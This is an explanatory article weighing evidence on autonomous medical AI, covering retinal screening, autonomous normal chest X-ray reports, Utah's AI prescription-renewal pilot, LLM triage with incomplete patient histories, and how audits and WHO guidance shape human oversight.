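### Diabetic eye disease and normal chest X-rays

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first product to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor for it to recommend either, staff can retake them or refer the patient.

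In the trial of 900 participants at 10 primary care sites that led to its authorisation, the software had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%. It missed about one in eight people with the disease, though the repeat test gives another chance to detect it. The FDA also excluded some patients from the authorised use, including pregnant women and people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision.

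Some software makes the final decision on a chest X-ray only when it finds nothing wrong. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes the best-known example, ChestLink, which received EU certification in 2022. ChestLink writes the report for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to a radiologist.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested the product on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Chest radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal. The software would have cleared 120 of the normal ones and 10 of the abnormal ones. It was safe mainly because it cleared so few X-rays, and it would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their work.

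The hospitals' original reports had identified about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99% for the software. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because a radiologist may leave out a minor or long-standing finding on purpose. Nobody acted on the software's reports, so the study does not show how using the software this way would affect patients. In England, NICE rules out this kind of use for X-rays requested by GPs by requiring that clinicians also review them.

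### Prescription renewals in Utah

A programme in Utah goes further, because the AI's decision leads directly to treatment. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), a state agency, signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The state waived laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

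The chatbot can renew a medicine only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that 192 medicines are eligible, including some for asthma, anxiety and depression. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company is supposed to withdraw its doctors gradually. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the order goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

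Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says its AI agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its data for the state. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed.

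These results are also weak evidence about autonomous prescribing, because doctors were still reviewing every refill in July, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). An earlier analysis relayed by the law firm Hooper Lundy rated the known incidents as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst, but a doctor's review protected the patients in it.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and 11 of its members asked for the programme to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing each refill. The two sides were partly arguing about different stages of the programme. Physician review is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it doesn't show that the last stage will be safe.

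The state has since approved other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI) and two large health systems that have signed on.

### Why a reviewer can make care worse

The main argument for letting AI decide alone is that a reviewer introduces errors as well as removing them. Suppose software classifies 10,000 retinal photographs and gets 300 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors fixes 150 results. If the same reviewer also overturns 2% of the 9,700 correct results, 194 become wrong, and patients as a group would have been better off without the review.

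The argument depends on how selectively the reviewer overrules the software. With the same 150 corrections, the review would do more good than harm if the reviewer overturned fewer than about 1.5% of the correct results. A hospital can measure this with the accuracy formula for a clinician and an AI before deciding whether to remove the reviewer. The hospital should count a missed case as worse than an unnecessary referral.

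Clinicians who review AI advice don't always stop dangerous recommendations. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which an LLM gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed that advice, at least in part, in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Without clinicians, patients would have received all of the harmful advice, though supporters of autonomy can point out that the clinicians failed more often than they succeeded.

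Waiting for a reviewer also delays care, and some patients never come back. The ACCESS trial, published in 2024, offered young people with diabetes either an autonomous AI eye test at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of those referred. The trial measured whether people were examined, not whether the examination saved their sight, but even an accurate specialist can't help patients who don't attend. A four-dollar prescription renewal in Utah could similarly keep someone without a car or a regular doctor from running out of medicine.

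The 2026 evidence for autonomous diagnosis by LLMs is promising but comes from selected cases. Sivanathan and colleagues, who oppose autonomy for now, describe a telemedicine study in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases in which the AI's confidence met a threshold, and agreement fell to 87.0% below it. The researchers also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. A narrow autonomous service could reasonably use the same filters, provided a clinician sees everyone else.

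### What a reviewer can add

A single AI program can repeat the same mistake for everyone it serves. If a country used one to screen a million adults for TB, 10,000 of whom had it, a software update that lowered sensitivity from 90% to 80% would cause it to miss 1,000 more cases. Human readers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to become less accurate at the same time.

A screening programme might not notice when the software misses someone with TB, because people with low scores rarely have a laboratory test. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of TB screening in Uganda, reports that this lack of confirmatory results makes the software's accuracy harder to estimate.

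The software can also misjudge unusual patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) reports that people who have had TB before may get falsely high scores, while people with HIV may have atypical X-rays that the software misses. A human reader won't always do better with these patients, but can notice that an X-ray looks strange or shows a tumour instead of TB.

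The software may also lack information that anyone in the room would have. Drug Topics (2026) notes that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, but a pharmacist can. Some other medicines on the Utah list are safe only with regular blood tests. According to researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic, the public documents do not show that the system can access the results. The researchers write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to a patient's existing health record.

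Passing uncertain cases to a doctor is a weaker safeguard when the system lacks relevant patient data. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription and the system has no access to the blood test, the request looks routine to the system.

Patients' wishes are easy to miss in the same way. Someone who takes an antidepressant may request a renewal while wondering whether to stop, and this may never come up in a short questionnaire. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah licensing board, said, "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." But some patients would rather use software than take a morning off work, and requiring an appointment ignores their wishes too. The WHO's advice to let patients refuse AI is sensible, but it works only where they can still see a clinician.

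Removing the clinician can make it unclear who is accountable. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows whose licence and insurance are at stake. Nonalgorithmic reports that responsibility in Utah could fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, which may make those remedies hard to use.

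### Language models and incomplete histories

Missing information is an especially serious problem for an LLM that talks to patients directly. Sivanathan and colleagues argued in July 2026 that LLMs are not yet safe for autonomous triage, in which the model decides how urgently a new patient needs care with little or no involvement from a clinician. The paper's title refers to clinical decision support in general, but its argument does not cover tools that advise clinicians.

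Eight of the paper's 13 authors, including the first, list Atman Labs, an AI company, as an affiliation. Several of the eight also work at universities or hospitals, and the other five authors list only such institutions. The authors declare no conflict of interest, but they conclude that triage needs "a different kind of computation", a conclusion that could benefit a company that develops one. Most of the evidence they cite comes from other research groups, so readers can judge it separately.

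The central example is a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot doesn't ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and routine follow-up. Every statement in its answer fits what she typed, but she could die as a result of following it.

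A doctor with little information about a patient's headache should consider more diagnoses, ask more questions and be quicker to order a scan, because missing a bleed is far worse than scanning a healthy person. LLMs have often failed to do this. In one set of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the history to 20% of the full information, and the share of cases the models flagged as too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

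In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, three LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios when researchers entered the full text. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the share fell below 34.5%, and participants did no better than people without AI. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, so the figures don't describe current products. The study still shows that a test with complete case descriptions can badly overestimate how well a chatbot will work for the public.

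A better interview may solve part of the problem. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI agents asked about symptoms systematically before suggesting a diagnosis. The agents' lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those from an ordinary chat and those of clinicians who worked from the same conversations. This is good evidence that LLM systems can learn to ask about symptoms. But the study mostly concerned everyday illnesses, so it can't show whether the agents would catch a rare emergency.

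Sivanathan and colleagues want developers to test autonomous triage on patients who leave out important facts, and to count a missed emergency as much worse than an unnecessary referral. They would also penalise excessive caution, since a system that sends everybody to hospital would miss no emergencies but would be useless for triage. These demands are reasonable, but few studies come close to meeting them. A review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

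### Checking each decision or supervising the system

Case-level oversight means that a person checks each result before it affects the patient. System-level oversight means that people decide what the software may do, audit its results and stop it if it performs badly. The TB recommendation removes case-level oversight of negative results but still depends on people to choose the threshold and check it locally.

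Utah's plan starts with oversight of each case and gradually replaces it. This is a sensible way to introduce autonomy, but 250 reviews can't rule out uncommon errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 reviews without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. The state can still learn from the later reviews, but they happen too late to stop an unsafe order.

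A regular audit with a stopping rule can limit the damage. Suppose software clears 20,000 chest X-rays a month as normal, but 0.5% of them show something important. Radiologists reread a random 500 each month and expect to find two or three errors. The hospital switches the software off if they find seven or more.

If the error rate rises to 2%, the radiologists have about an 87% chance of finding at least seven errors in the first month. If the software is working as usual, they will stop it unnecessarily about once in six years. That is quite good protection for reading 500 X-rays instead of 20,000. But in that first month at the higher error rate, the software would clear about 400 abnormal X-rays, and the audit sample would include only about 10 of them. The hospital would then have to reread the X-rays outside the sample and call patients back.

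Audits are more expensive when errors are rare and hard to confirm. In the earlier example of 1,000 people screened for TB, about 0.4% of those below the threshold had the disease. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, that share would rise to 0.8%. A programme would need to run laboratory tests on roughly 2,000 people with low scores to have a good chance of detecting the change. A poor country that adopted the software to save resources may not be able to afford such audits regularly.

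Under its draft specification, the WHO removes a product from its list of approved devices if the product stops meeting the requirements. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* recommends recording each AI result and what staff did about it, and checking accuracy again after a major software update. Utah's agreement expires after 12 months, but if a fault appears in the second month, the expiry date alone would leave the system in use for about ten more months.

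### Which kind of oversight the WHO requires

The WHO does not always require human oversight of each case. Its TB recommendation allows software to replace the human reader, and people with low scores can go home without a test.

The TB software doesn't really meet the standard in the WHO's 2021 exception, which calls for compelling evidence that AI does better than a human. Low-certainty evidence showed that the software was about as accurate as human readers. The guideline group accepted the software partly because many places had too few readers and because people with a positive result would have a laboratory test before treatment. In practice, the WHO seems willing to accept weaker evidence when the alternative is poor or absent care and another safeguard limits the harm.

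System-level oversight, by contrast, seems to be required in every case. The WHO calls for local checks of the TB software and, in its ethics guidance, for continuous validation and human supervision of AI in general. A hospital that installed autonomous software and never audited it would be relying solely on AI in the way the WHO forbids its own staff to do, even if the software were accurate.

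The WHO's texts are best read as requiring both kinds of oversight for open-ended diagnosis and treatment. The 2021 guidance tells hospitals that a clinician must interpret the information from AI, and the 2024 guidance warns against automated decisions by large multi-modal models. A chatbot that diagnoses new patients alone would therefore conflict with the WHO position, even if its developer audited it carefully.

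Utah's renewals are harder to classify. Whether a patient can safely continue a familiar medicine is a narrower question than what is causing a headache, but no laboratory test checks the software's answer before treatment. The pharmacist provides some protection, although nobody has shown how often pharmacists would catch an unsafe renewal. Until the state has that evidence and better results from the pilot, having a doctor review each order beforehand best fits the WHO's advice.
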